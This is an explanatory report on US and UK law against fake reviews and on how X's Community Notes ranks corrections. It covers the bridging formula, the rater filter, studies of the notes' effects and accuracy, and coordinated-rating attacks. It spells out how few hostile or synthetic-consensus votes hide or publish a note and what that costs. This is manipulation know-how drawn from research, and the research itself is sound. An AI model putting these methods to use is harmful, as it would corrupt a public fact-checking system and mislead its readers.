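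The US has reversed its policy on tools that write reviews. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, accused the AI writing service Rytr of letting subscribers generate false reviews, and a settlement banned the company from offering any service that wrote reviews. The FTC set that order aside in December 2025. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, reports that the FTC found the complaint legally insufficient and the order an undue burden on AI innovation. It is still illegal for a business to post fake reviews, including those written by AI.

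### The law in the United States and Britain

The FTC's rule on reviews took full effect on 21 October 2024. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), a standard letter to suspected offenders, sets out the rule in full. A business may not write, sell or buy a review that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described. It also may not reward people for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, which covers the refunds in the Facebook groups. Star ratings without text count as reviews. The rule also bans the sale of fake followers and similar signs of influence, but it has no clause specifically against selling aged accounts. Because it mainly targets businesses, it does not cover unpaid customers who review-bomb a game.

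Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. If each bought review counted as one violation and drew the maximum, a one in 2,700 chance of being penalised would double the expected cost of the $19.40 review. The threat therefore depends on how often the FTC acts, and at first it rarely did. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that by late December 2025 the FTC had alleged a breach of the rule in one case, against a business-coaching company called Growth Cave, and had sent warning letters to ten other companies.

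Enforcement picked up in 2026. *Seeing Stars* (National Law Review, May 2026) called the period "the Age of Enforcement". In April, the FTC had accused TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller, of using five-star reviews written by its own staff or by customers who received free products or discounts for them. The final order was for $4 million, but the company and its two principals could not afford that, so the FTC agreed to suspend the rest once they had paid $750,000.

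The US Justice Department, acting for the FTC, and the state of Illinois also sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago company. The FTC alleges that the company created thousands of listings for nonexistent home-repair firms and posted fake five-star reviews to dilute one-star reviews from real customers. Raising the average of ten honest one-star reviews to 4.5 takes 70 fake five-star reviews, which is cheap if nobody has to buy anything. Newsroom America's *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme* (2026) reports that in October a court temporarily halted the business of Digital Forensics Corporation, which the FTC accuses of deceiving victims of sexual blackmail and using deceptive review practices.

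Most of the sellers that He and colleagues studied would be harder for American courts to reach. The researchers found trademark records for about 70% of the products, and 84% of those belonged to sellers in China. American courts can easily reach Amazon, but the rule's ban on fake reviews exempts a website that merely hosts them.

British law puts more of the burden on the website. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans writing or commissioning fake reviews, and it requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep fake ones out. Its consumer provisions came into force in April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces them, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. The authority had been investigating misleading reviews since May 2020, and in June 2025, under the older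 law, Amazon promised it to improve detection and to penalise both the sellers who buy fake reviews and the people who write them. Sherry He and colleagues had seen no sign of Amazon banning sellers who bought reviews or lowering their products in search results. Either penalty could cost a seller far more than the reviews did, and Amazon can impose it on a seller in any country.

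## How Community Notes scores agreement between opposed raters

Community Notes lets users of X (formerly Twitter) write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's corrections. It uses bridging to choose which corrections the public sees. Unlike most Metacritic reviewers of *The Last of Us Part II*, its raters build up the voting history that bridging needs. The system also relies on rater reputation, ignoring raters with a poor record.

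### From an 84% rule to bridging

Twitter began work on the idea at the end of 2019. In *The Making of Community Notes*, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues give three reasons for trying an alternative to professional fact-checking: it often took days, it covered few posts, and many people did not want a technology or media company to decide what was misleading. The pilot opened as Birdwatch in January 2021, with 500 participants on the first day and between about 1,000 and 10,000 for a long time afterwards. People had to visit a separate site to read the notes.

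The pilot counted votes under a supermajority rule that required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". Popular notes were not always good. Poynter (2021) looked at 2,695 notes in February 2021 and found that about 7% had the "helpful" label, and that fewer than two thirds of those linked to any source other than another tweet. One note, the highest-scoring on its tweet, cited a *Time* article about efforts to protect the 2020 election but left out the context needed to understand the article's mention of a "conspiracy". Twitter changed its algorithm on 17 February, and the notes on that tweet lost the label.

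A percentage rule is also easy to brigade. The average pilot note had ten ratings. If five of them were "helpful", 22 organised supporters could lift the note over 84%. If all ten were "helpful", two hostile votes would drop it below 84%. Twitter published its code and ratings, so anyone could work out how many votes an attack required. Baxter and his colleagues wanted to keep both public and concluded that they could not simply add up votes. They spent a long time on variants of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, before settling on bridging, which did best in their tests. Twitter ran it for several months with about a fifth of its US audience, then opened it to the whole country in October 2022 and to the rest of the world that December.

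Meta, which has ended third-party fact-checking for its US users, now runs a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It tells users that a note is more likely to be published if contributors with a history of rating differently agree that it is helpful. TikTok and Google have also introduced community notes. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Gaming Consensus* that only X and Meta have disclosed their bridging algorithms for fact-checking, and that both use matrix factorization.

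### The formula

Raters mark a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the algorithm records as 1, 0.5 or 0. A table with a row for every rater and a column for every note would be almost entirely blank. In Birdwatch's first 45 weeks, contributors wrote 15,368 notes, and the average rater rated 21 of them. Matrix factorization summarizes such a sparse table with a few hidden numbers for each rater and each item. It became famous as a way to predict which films a person would like from their own and other people's ratings of other films.

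Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the version that Twitter adopted. It predicts the rating that rater *u* gives to note *n* as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The four terms are:

- μ, a constant for the whole system, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- i_u, the rater's leniency. It is positive for people who approve of more notes than most.
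- i_n, the note's helpfulness score, which is the part of its support that viewpoint and leniency do not explain.
- f_u · f_n, the rater's viewpoint score multiplied by the note's. The product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

Suppose μ is 0.17 and a note has a helpfulness score of 0.45 and a viewpoint score of −0.6. For a rater of average leniency (i_u = 0) with a viewpoint score of −0.5, the predicted rating is 0.17 + 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.92, which is close to "helpful". For an equally lenient rater at +0.5, the last term changes sign and the prediction drops to 0.32. A film service would use predictions like these to recommend different films to the two people. Community Notes discards them and keeps the note's helpfulness score of 0.45, which is the same for everyone.

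The algorithm works out viewpoint scores from the ratings alone, so two people get similar scores if they tend to approve and reject the same notes. The plus and minus signs have no meaning of their own, because reversing all of them would leave every prediction unchanged. Twitter used ratings instead of guessing people's politics from the posts they liked because it wanted the public to be able to reproduce every score from published data. Baxter and colleagues also think ratings are more sincere than likes, since a rating helps decide whether a note appears.

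The algorithm represents each viewpoint as a single number, so it can capture only one line of disagreement. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second number, but it only reduced the typical error in predicting held-back ratings from 0.076 to 0.073. They expected to add more numbers as the system grew, but X still used one in 2026. The algorithm therefore largely fails to capture disputes that cut across the main line, such as one between two countries that each have supporters in both political camps.

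### What the algorithm minimises

To find all these numbers at once, a computer starts with rough values and adjusts them repeatedly to make the following total as small as possible. The sum runs over every rating in the data:

Σ [ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 (f_u² + f_n²) ]

The first part measures how badly the predictions miss. The other two penalize large values, a technique called regularization. Statisticians use it to keep a few data points from influencing a model too much, and here it also favors viewpoint as the explanation for a note's support. The penalty on helpfulness and leniency is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so when viewpoint can account for the support, that explanation usually carries a smaller penalty. Only the support that viewpoint cannot easily explain raises the helpfulness score. Wojcik and colleagues chose this imbalance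 because they thought showing a bad note would do more harm than missing a good one.

X publishes a note if its helpfulness score reaches about 0.40. In the 2022 version, notes scoring −0.08 or lower got the label "not helpful", and those in between stayed at "needs more ratings". Notes with fewer than five ratings got no label.

### Two notes with the same average

A small example shows how the formula separates broad support from one-sided support. The example ignores regularization at first and treats the raters' own scores as known, so the predicted rating for a single note, plotted against the rater's viewpoint, is a straight line. The line's slope is the note's viewpoint score. The note's helpfulness score is the line's height at viewpoint zero, minus a baseline for μ and the raters' leniency.

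Notes A and B each have 20 ratings. For Note A, eighteen raters at +0.5 call it helpful and two at −0.5 call it not helpful. The best-fitting line runs from 0 at −0.5 to 1 at +0.5, so its height in the middle is 0.50. For Note B, twelve raters at +0.5 and six at −0.5 call it helpful, while two at −0.5 call it not helpful. The best-fitting line runs from 0.75 at −0.5 to 1 at +0.5, so its height in the middle is 0.875.

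Both notes have an average rating of 0.90 and would have passed the 84% rule. With an illustrative baseline of 0.17, A's helpfulness score is 0.33 and B's is about 0.71, so X would publish only B.

When the two groups are equally far from zero, as here, the height in the middle is the plain average of their approval rates, regardless of each group's size. A "helpful" vote raises the score most when it comes from the side that has so far supported the note least. If another 1,000 supporters at +0.5 rated Note A, its overall average would rise to 0.998, but its height would stay at 0.50. One more "helpful" rating from −0.5 would raise the height to 0.67 and the score to 0.50, enough for publication.

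Restoring the penalties, with the baseline and the raters' scores still fixed, changes the notes' scores only slightly, to 0.32 for A and 0.61 for B. The penalties matter more for a note that only one side has rated. Suppose 20 raters at +0.5 all call Note C helpful and nobody else rates it. Without penalties, these ratings fit an excellent note and a partisan one equally well, because any number of lines pass through a single point. With penalties, the algorithm attributes more of C's support to viewpoint than to quality and gives it a helpfulness score of 0.35, just short of publication. If both penalties had been 0.03, the score would have been 0.65.

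| Note | "Helpful" at +0.5 | "Helpful" at −0.5 | Average rating | Score without penalties | Score with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| B | 12 of 12 | 6 of 8 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| C | 20 of 20 | no ratings | 1.00 | undetermined | 0.35 |

More votes from raters with the same viewpoint would not help Note C, because the penalties apply once per rating and grow in proportion to the votes. But C would pass if its supporters' viewpoint were slightly milder. If all 20 were at +0.3 instead of +0.5, their viewpoint would explain less of their approval, and C would score 0.52. The real algorithm also re-estimates every rater's scores as ratings arrive, and X has added other safeguards, some of them against coordinated raters.

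In the pilot data, the notes with the highest and lowest helpfulness scores mostly had viewpoint scores near zero, and most notes were highly polarised. Baxter thinks so few notes win broad agreement partly because some contributors are less diligent than others, but he says the algorithm also imposes some of this pattern.

Community Notes seems to favour specific statements, although bridging can favour platitudes, as the peace institute ICIP warned about public dialogues. Baxter gives the example of a note that a bombing video is two years old, which people on both sides of a war can accept. His interviewer had noticed that the polarised notes tended to be more general, such as an assertion that the 2020 election was fair. A likely reason is that a note has to correct a particular post, which a vague note doesn't do.

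### Earning the right to write

Bridging limits what a faction can publish, but it does not stop people from flooding the system with poor notes. The quality of contributions varied widely in the pilot, so Twitter made people earn the ability to write notes.

Anyone joining Birdwatch in 2022 needed a phone number from a trusted US carrier, an account at least six months old and no recent violations of Twitter's rules. Twitter gave each newcomer a "Rating Impact" of zero and let them write notes only after it reached five. Social Media Today quotes the company's explanation that this number rises when a contributor rates a note before its status is known and the rating matches the eventual status. It falls when the two conflict. Contributors who repeatedly write notes that others find unhelpful can lose the right to write them.

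Twitter first applied the requirement to new contributors, in September 2022. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* quotes Twitter's later announcement that average note quality had risen so much that everyone would have to qualify, including people who had joined earlier. Twitter gave no figures in the announcement, so it is hard to say how much quality improved or how many good writers the rule put off.

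Readers cannot see this reputation. Contributors originally wrote under their own names, partly because the designers thought that expertise would build trust. But many were uncomfortable with their names appearing on a correction to the president, and Twitter made contributions anonymous. Baxter's colleague Keith Coleman came to think that a note should be judged by its text and sources, regardless of who wrote it.

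### Filtering raters and fitting again

A separate test decides whose ratings count. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page in X's guide for contributors, describes a score for each rater, which is a form of rater reputation and has nothing to do with the helpfulness score of a note:

rater's score = (s − 10h) / t

Here *t* is the number of the rater's ratings that qualify for the test, and *s* is the number of those that matched the note's final status. The term *h* is the number of notes that the rater called helpful although a strong consensus of other raters had marked them as harassment or abuse. A rater needs a score of at least 0.66.

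A rater with 30 qualifying ratings, 24 of them matches, scores 0.80 and passes. If that person had also rated one abusive note helpful, the score would be (24 − 10) / 30, or 0.47, and their ratings would stop counting. They would need 18 more matches in a row to pass again.

A rating counts toward a rater's record only if the rater could not have known the note's outcome. They must have rated the note before it first received a status and within 48 hours of its creation, because X releases the ratings after that. The note must also have later become "helpful" or "not helpful". Without the time limits, an attacker could build a perfect record by agreeing with old verdicts.

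Raters also need at least ten ratings in total. Those who write notes must have at least five "helpful" notes for every "not helpful" one, and their notes' average helpfulness score must be at least 0.05. Deleting a bad note doesn't remove it from the record.

The algorithm therefore runs in two rounds. It first fits the formula to everyone with enough ratings and gives each note a provisional label. It then uses those labels to score the raters, drops everyone who fails a test, and fits the formula again to the remaining ratings to produce the final labels. The filter is all or nothing, although the guide describes it as giving some contributors more weight. A person who matches 65 outcomes in 100 instead of 66 loses their entire vote. Finer per-rater weights are possible.

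In the 2022 data, the filters removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings, and left 5,787 of 7,088 notes with a final score. The filters excluded many honest contributors, probably because they had rated too few notes early enough to build a record.

### Consensus judges the raters who make it

The filter is circular because raters create the provisional labels that determine which raters stay. If raters from both camps wrongly approve a note, they each get a match, while anyone who spotted the mistake gets a miss. A specialist who often sees problems others overlook could fall below 0.66 because of correct ratings, and the second fit would then be more likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

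Bridging makes this less dangerous than in a system that judges raters against the majority. A large camp can't easily produce a "helpful" label alone and use it to expel its opponents. The test also ignores notes that never receive a verdict, including many of the most divisive. A partisan who always votes with their own side on such notes isn't penalized, provided they rate the clear cases as others do.

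That leniency protects raters who sincerely hold minority views, but it also makes insincere raters harder to detect. An attacker can earn a good record on uncontroversial notes and later use it to influence the note they are targeting. The filter is better at catching people who vote carelessly or reject nearly everything than people who save their dishonest votes for particular notes.

Raters are also supposed to say whether they find a note helpful, but they earn reputation by predicting what other raters will decide, and these two tasks can conflict. Hiding the outcome prevents raters from copying it, but they can still guess, and newcomers who want to write notes have a reason to do so. If many did, the apparent agreement between camps would partly reflect shared expectations about the outcome.

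### Do readers believe the notes?

Wojcik and colleagues, all Twitter employees, tested the algorithm on Twitter users who did not take part in Birdwatch. One randomly chosen group saw a tweet that contributors had flagged, and another saw a flagged tweet with a note. Both groups then said whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. A third group saw a flagged tweet with a note and said whether the note was helpful.

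The December 2021 survey had 7,387 respondents and 38 notes, chosen from those that eight candidate algorithms ranked highest. People who saw a note selected by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading claim than people who saw no note. People who saw a note selected by the 84% rule were 22% less likely to agree, the same as for all the notes together. Notes chosen by bridging were also about three percentage points more popular with Democrats and ten points more popular with Republicans than notes chosen by the other methods.

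Twitter used these results to choose its algorithm, and the best performer among several candidates usually does less well when tested again. In an April 2022 test with 15,935 respondents and 46 new notes, the reduction was about 26%. The bar for including a note in the test was lower than the bar for publication, which may also have weakened the effect. The share of people who strongly disagreed with the tweet was 29% without a note and 44% with one. The researchers found no significant difference between the parties in how much notes changed people's agreement. Nearly 80% of Democrats and almost half of Republicans found the selected notes at least somewhat helpful.

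The April survey did not include notes chosen by the 84% rule, so the evidence that bridging works better than counting votes comes from the December survey, which had already been used to pick the winner.

However, the notes had no significant effect when the researchers asked whether the tweet was accurate instead of whether people agreed with its claim. They suspect that some readers accept the correction but still call a tweet accurate because they think it expresses a larger truth. That is plausible, but it also means the size of the benefit depends on which question one thinks matters.

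### Do notes slow the spread of false posts?

Twitter also ran an experiment during ordinary use in August and September 2022, showing notes to a random subset of users. Those who could see the notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts the notes were attached to. Because of technical delays, Twitter sometimes misidentified who had seen a note, so the true effect was probably larger. But an experiment on individuals doesn't measure the total effect on a post's spread, because each person who declines to share it also keeps it from their followers.

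In *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) measured whole posts instead. They followed 40,074 posts for which someone had proposed a note between March and June 2023, and recorded each one's engagement every five minutes. X attached a note to 6,753 of them. For each of these, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts without a published note that matched the post's views, likes, replies and reposts over time until its note appeared. They estimated the note's effect from the difference between the post and its control afterwards.

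| Measure | Reduction in the 48 hours after the note | Reduction in the total since posting |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 45.7% | 11.4% |
| Likes | 43.5% | 13.0% |
| Replies | 22.9% | 7.3% |
| Views | 14.0% | 5.7% |

The two columns differ because notes arrive late. The average post with a note had 1,975 reposts by the end of the period, compared with about 2,230 expected without one. If that reduction of 254 is 45.7% of the reposts still to come when the note appeared, about three quarters of the expected total had already happened. Notes had the largest effect on posts that received them early or were drawing heavy engagement. They also shortened the chains in which one person reposts from another, by more than the drop in reposts would explain.

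The comparison works only if posts with and without a published note are otherwise alike. Slaughter and colleagues matched the posts' past popularity but not their content. A post that attracts a widely accepted correction may be more plainly false than one that does not, and users might have lost interest in it anyway. As a check, they pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier and found no effect during that hour, so such a loss of interest could explain the result only if it began at about the time the note appeared.

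Notes appear late partly because bridging requires the algorithm to wait for ratings from people who disagree. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025) review research on the system in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*. They cite a finding by Renault and colleagues that notes take 15 hours on average to appear, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. They also cite studies which found that introducing Community Notes did not substantially reduce engagement with misleading posts across the platform.

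Baxter and colleagues reply that professional fact-checks are often even slower. In the first days of the Israel–Hamas war, they say, notes took a median of about five hours, while fact-checkers published some of the same corrections two to four days later. X has since cut the interval between scoring runs from hours to minutes. It also lets experienced contributors write notes about an image or video, and these notes appear automatically on other posts with the same media. Counting one delay per note leaves out those copies, so it overstates how long readers wait in such cases.

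Mohammadi's review describes research by Chuai and colleagues which found that after a note appeared on a post, anger in the replies rose by 13.2% and moral outrage by 16%. The effect was stronger on political posts. The replies may be angry with the person who posted the falsehood, but the finding gives less reason to hope that bridging will reduce hostility as well as misinformation.

### Are published notes accurate?

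The algorithm measures agreement between raters and does not check facts. The theory is that people who usually disagree will rarely approve of the same false note, though Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that such agreement does not guarantee accuracy.

Allen and colleagues tested the theory on one subject in a 2024 research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*. They collected 657 notes about COVID-19 vaccines, mostly on side effects and conspiracy theories, according to Scimex's *Community notes can help counter COVID-19 vax misinformation on X (formerly Twitter)*. They assessed the accuracy of a random sample of 205 from the year after the worldwide launch. The reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19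 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024) reports that the reviewers judged 97% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% (one note) inaccurate, and that about half of the notes cited highly credible sources, 44% moderately credible ones and 7% low-credibility ones.

This is a strong result for a system run by anonymous volunteers on a bitterly disputed subject. But vaccine safety has a large scientific literature that contributors can cite, and accuracy may be lower where the facts are still emerging, as in the first hours of a war. The figures also don't measure how much of the accuracy is due to bridging. Measuring that would require comparing the published notes with those X did not publish, many of which may also have been correct. An algorithm can achieve a very low error rate by publishing few notes, and most proposed notes never appear.

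## Coordinated raters against Community Notes

An organised group can attack Community Notes by voting down an accurate note so that a misleading post stays uncorrected, or by voting up a bad note so that it appears under someone else's post. Compared with a plain vote count, bridging makes it much harder to publish a bad note but easier to hide a good one, because the group only has to prevent agreement between raters who usually disagree. The best-documented campaigns so far have all tried to hide notes.

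### Campaigns to hide notes

During the UK's 2024 general election, five X accounts worked together to remove corrective notes from tweets by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and other Conservative accounts, according to an analysis by Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. On 84 tweets, the five accounts rated down 97% of the corrective notes. They also posted "No Note Needed" notes, which contributors use to argue that a post is not misleading, sometimes with identical wording. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election.

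Notes on these tweets lost their "helpful" status more often than usual, apparently because of the five accounts. But an election also draws ordinary party supporters who dislike seeing their own side corrected, and their ratings would have had the same effect. Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts. X publishes ratings under aliases, and neither X nor the Conservative and Labour press offices answered Indicator's questions. Some of the group's arguments were correct, and some of the notes it opposed survived.

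Other campaigns recruit openly. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism describes one in CJR's *Get Noted* (2025). An X account called Shadow of Ezra claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine in a recorded phone call. A note contradicting this reached "helpful" status within about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note "not helpful", and about a day later the note lost that status. The Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals from this channel and one other. Only enrolled contributors can rate notes, so few people may have acted on the appeal.

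A note can also fail to appear when nobody has organised against it. Indicator relays a case from India, where a misleading post about the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi still had no visible note after nine days because some raters insisted it needed none. A missing note is therefore weak evidence of brigading unless the same accounts are involved repeatedly.

### Why a few hostile votes are enough

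X publishes a note once its helpfulness score reaches 0.40 and it meets some other conditions, so many published notes score only slightly above that threshold. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, rebuilt X's main scoring model from public data and found that the median published note scored 0.416.

A hostile vote also moves a note further than a friendly one. In the 2022 formula, the penalty on a note's helpfulness score grew with its number of ratings. X's production code now uses the same penalty for every note, which Laprevotte shows is equivalent to adding about nine ratings that count as zero. In X's data, the constant μ and the average rater's leniency are both about 0.17, so the model predicts a rating of 0.34 before accounting for the note itself. (The examples in the previous section used a lower baseline.) Ignoring viewpoints, a "helpful" vote adds 0.66 to the note's total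 and a "not helpful" vote subtracts 0.34. The score is that total divided by the number of ratings plus nine.

To keep a score of 0.40, a note needs another 0.40 for every vote it receives. A "helpful" vote gives it 0.26 more than it needs, while a "not helpful" vote leaves it 0.74 short, nearly three times as much. If a note has 57 ratings, the median for those X publishes, it needs 13 more "helpful" votes to rise from 0.35 to 0.40, but five "not helpful" votes will bring it from 0.45 to below 0.40, and two are enough if it starts at 0.416.

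X lets some published notes keep their status until their score falls below 0.39, rather than 0.40. In the last example, that would take a third hostile vote. Another rule helps attackers by raising the threshold to 0.50 for notes that draw many specific complaints, such as missing sources.

Laprevotte simulated attacks on 10,000 published notes and 10,000 pending ones, using accounts that already had a rating history.

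| Established accounts used (at most) | Published notes hidden | Pending notes published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 82.9% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 92.6% | 66.5% |

Brand-new accounts were less effective, but one still hid 13.6% of notes and five hid 48.4%. These percentages are rough because Laprevotte's model leaves out several of X's filters, passes only about 60% of the notes that X's main model published, and assumes that nobody else votes in response. Still, they make it plausible that five accounts could have removed many of the notes in the British case.

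### A veto for each side

Requiring agreement from both sides lets either side block a note, and each vote from the smaller side affects the score more. Suppose 50 raters with a viewpoint score of +0.5 and ten at −0.5 all rate a note helpful. With X's production penalties and the baseline of 0.34, the note scores 0.53. If four of the ten switch to "not helpful", the score drops to 0.39 and the note fails, although 56 of the 60 raters (93%) still rate it helpful. The note would pass with a score of 0.49 if the four who switched were among the 50 instead.

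This is the intended behaviour when the four are sincere, because a note that 40% of one side rejects has not bridged the divide. But the algorithm treats sincere and tactical objections the same way. Supporters of whoever a note corrects often have the most reason to hide it, and their votes already carry the most weight because few others on their side have approved the note.

### What happens when many raters are hostile

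With real ratings, researchers rarely know which notes deserved to be published, so in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated ratings. They gave each of 20,000 notes a true helpfulness and a true viewpoint, and each of 10,750 raters a true leniency and a true viewpoint. They then generated about 1.84 million ratings, distributed among notes and raters much as they are on X. They counted a note as good if its true helpfulness was above 0.40 and its true viewpoint was between −0.5 and 0.5, the limits X applies to its own estimates.

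In one set of simulations, some raters were saboteurs who acted independently and rated down any note they thought was good enough to publish. When about 12% of raters did this every time, the algorithm published no good notes. The same happened when more than 20% did it about 70% of the time. The share of bad notes that got through barely changed, so the only notes the algorithm still published were bad.

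In another set, the saboteurs coordinated against good notes from one side of the viewpoint scale and rated everything else honestly. The attack began to hurt the targeted notes when saboteurs made up about 5% of raters, and at about 20% the algorithm published none of the good ones. The share of all targeted notes that it published fell from around 20% to around 1%. Notes from the other side were largely unaffected, so a casual observer would still have thought the system worked.

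These simulations assumed that honest raters were not polarised and rated notes from both sides equally often. In less favourable conditions, between 5% and 19% of raters could suppress 90% of the good notes they targeted. Even in the favourable case, the algorithm missed 30–40% of good notes without any saboteurs.

### Why the rater filter stops working

X's rater filter is supposed to catch these saboteurs by dropping anyone whose ratings match too few of the notes' outcomes. In the simulations, it removed almost all of them while they were rare, but hardly any past the breakdown point, because by then they were helping to decide the outcomes.

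Suppose a saboteur has rated 30 notes. The saboteur voted honestly on 18 and matched the outcome each time, but rated the other 12, which are good notes, "not helpful". If those 12 still become "helpful", the saboteur's record is 18 out of 30, or 0.60, which is below the required 0.66. But if enough saboteurs keep the 12 notes from passing in the first round, the notes have no outcome and drop out of the calculation, so the record becomes 18 out of 18. If the saboteurs push the notes down to "not helpful", the saboteur gets 12 more matches, and every honest rater who approved of those notes gets a miss.

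Truong and colleagues found that even when the filter removed a good portion of coordinated saboteurs, most of the raters it removed were honest, and that switching it off made little difference to the results. They suggest looking instead for raters who undervalue published notes. Other researchers have proposed replacing the filter's pass-or-fail test with a finer measure of each rater's quality.

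### From the simulation to X

Indicator presents the simulations as consistent with its British findings, but the two describe attacks of very different sizes. In X's data from June 2025, 12% of the roughly 1.15 million raters would be nearly 140,000 people, and five accounts are a negligible share of that. The comparison makes more sense for a single note, since simulated notes had 92 ratings on average and 12% of those is about 11 votes. A group that chooses its targets can reach that share of the votes on a few notes without being a noticeable share of all raters, although the rater filter would still work against it.

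The simulations include the scoring formula and the rater filter but none of X's measures against coordination. X looks for accounts whose ratings appear coordinated, checks scores with its most active raters excluded, requires minimum support from both sides, and compares scores with those from a sample of raters. It also briefly holds back notes that have just passed. The breakdown points of 12% and 20% therefore apply to the core system, and the full system may tolerate more. How much more is unknown because nobody has published the same test with all the safeguards on.

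X might also detect a successful campaign because far fewer notes from the targeted side would appear. But X would have to know which side each note belongs to, and in the simulations the algorithm estimated notes' viewpoints less accurately under attack. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend some outside check on notes' viewpoints.

### Publishing a bad note with feigned disagreement

An attacker who wants to publish a bad note has to supply support from both camps. Selvam and colleagues studied how hard that is in a paper presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The seven researchers came from Stanford University and X, and four of them work on Community Notes.

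Community Notes is vulnerable to coordinated raters because of its design, not a programming mistake. An account's viewpoint score depends only on its past ratings, and contributors choose which notes to rate and how. One operator can therefore make accounts appear to hold opposing views, then have them agree on a note to create a false consensus.

A simulation added 100 such accounts, with 100 ratings each, to X's real data. Their viewpoint scores ranged from −0.4 to 0.4, while those of genuine raters range from about −1 to 1. The researchers then estimated the smallest number of extra ratings needed to raise each note above the threshold, using notes less than two weeks old, whose status X had not yet locked. They made one estimate with the range of viewpoints the simulated accounts had reached and another with the full range.

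| Notes with a helpfulness score below | Share liftable with fewer than 10 ratings (viewpoints −0.4 to 0.4) | Share liftable with fewer than 10 ratings (viewpoints −1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all unpublished) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure is that attackers could get up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores published. That assumes they can reach the most extreme viewpoints, and 7.0% is the better estimate of what the simulation showed to be possible. No note that scored below −0.05, about where X labels a note "not helpful", could be published with so few votes. Selvam and colleagues call the notes in the lower half "lower quality", but a low score can also mean that a note has few ratings or that only one side likes it, so some of the notes that attackers could publish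 this way would be accurate.

Laprevotte's simulation used different methods and included X's minimum for support. Its result was similar, with ten established accounts publishing 18.3% of pending notes.

### The price of a note

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of publishing one note as

cost = votes needed × (accounts needed per vote × cost of an account + cost of a vote)

For coordinated raters, the main expense is a phone number for each account, which costs about $3 a month on a cheap American plan. Each vote also takes about ten seconds of labor, worth five cents at California's minimum wage. Anyone can currently rate any note, so each vote needs only one account, and ten votes cost 10 × ($3 + $0.05) = $30.50, less than the price of two of the bought Amazon reviews described earlier.

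This estimate leaves out the ratings that give the accounts their viewpoints. Each account cast 100 of these in the simulation, so ten accounts would need 1,000, which adds $50 at five cents each. The accounts must also be at least six months old. However, an operator can spread these costs by using the same accounts against many notes. The estimate also assumes that nobody else votes. A newly published note attracts more raters, who may vote a bad one down again, and the attacker would have to outvote them to keep it published.

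### When "not helpful" raises a score

Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" vote can raise a note's helpfulness score. This can happen when nearly all the existing raters have similar viewpoints and the new rater is further out on the same side.

Note C in the previous section had 20 raters at +0.5, all of whom called it helpful, and a score of 0.35 under the 2022 penalties. If a rater at +1 now calls it "not helpful", its score rises to 0.50, whereas a "helpful" vote would raise it only to 0.39. This happens because the best-fitting line has to fall steeply between +0.5 and +1, which makes it higher at the middle of the scale, where the algorithm reads off the score. The production penalty reduces this effect for notes with so few ratings, so the same "not helpful" vote raises the score only from 0.31 to 0.34.

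The formula in effect predicts that people on the other side would like the note, although none of them has rated it. X would not publish Note C, because it also requires support from raters on that side, but the researchers still consider this an undesirable property of the formula. It also means X cannot assume that everyone who votes against a note is trying to stop it.

### How X tries to detect coordination

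X's correlated-rater detection looks for accounts that rate the same notes in the same way more often than expected. It can discard their ratings, or rescore the notes without them and look for large changes. Selvam and colleagues consider it the safeguard best suited to countering synthetic consensus, because the pattern becomes clearer each time an operator reuses the same accounts. The five accounts in the British case would have produced this pattern, since they repeatedly appeared together on the same politicians' tweets. A crowd that gathers once after an appeal on Telegram produces a much weaker pattern.

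X also calculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters. If that score falls below a set level, the note has to wait for more ratings. This limits the influence of a few very active accounts, but it has little effect on an operator who uses each account sparingly.

To be published, a note also needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, and sometimes more. This stops a one-sided crowd from exploiting gaps in the formula, such as the one that lifted Note C. It does little against synthetic consensus, because the operator already has accounts on both sides, and Selvam and colleagues think the operator would need only a few more votes. The rule may even help people who want to hide notes. Laprevotte describes the minimum as "helpful" votes minus "not helpful" ones, in which case each "not helpful" vote cancels a "helpful" one.

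### Asking a random sample

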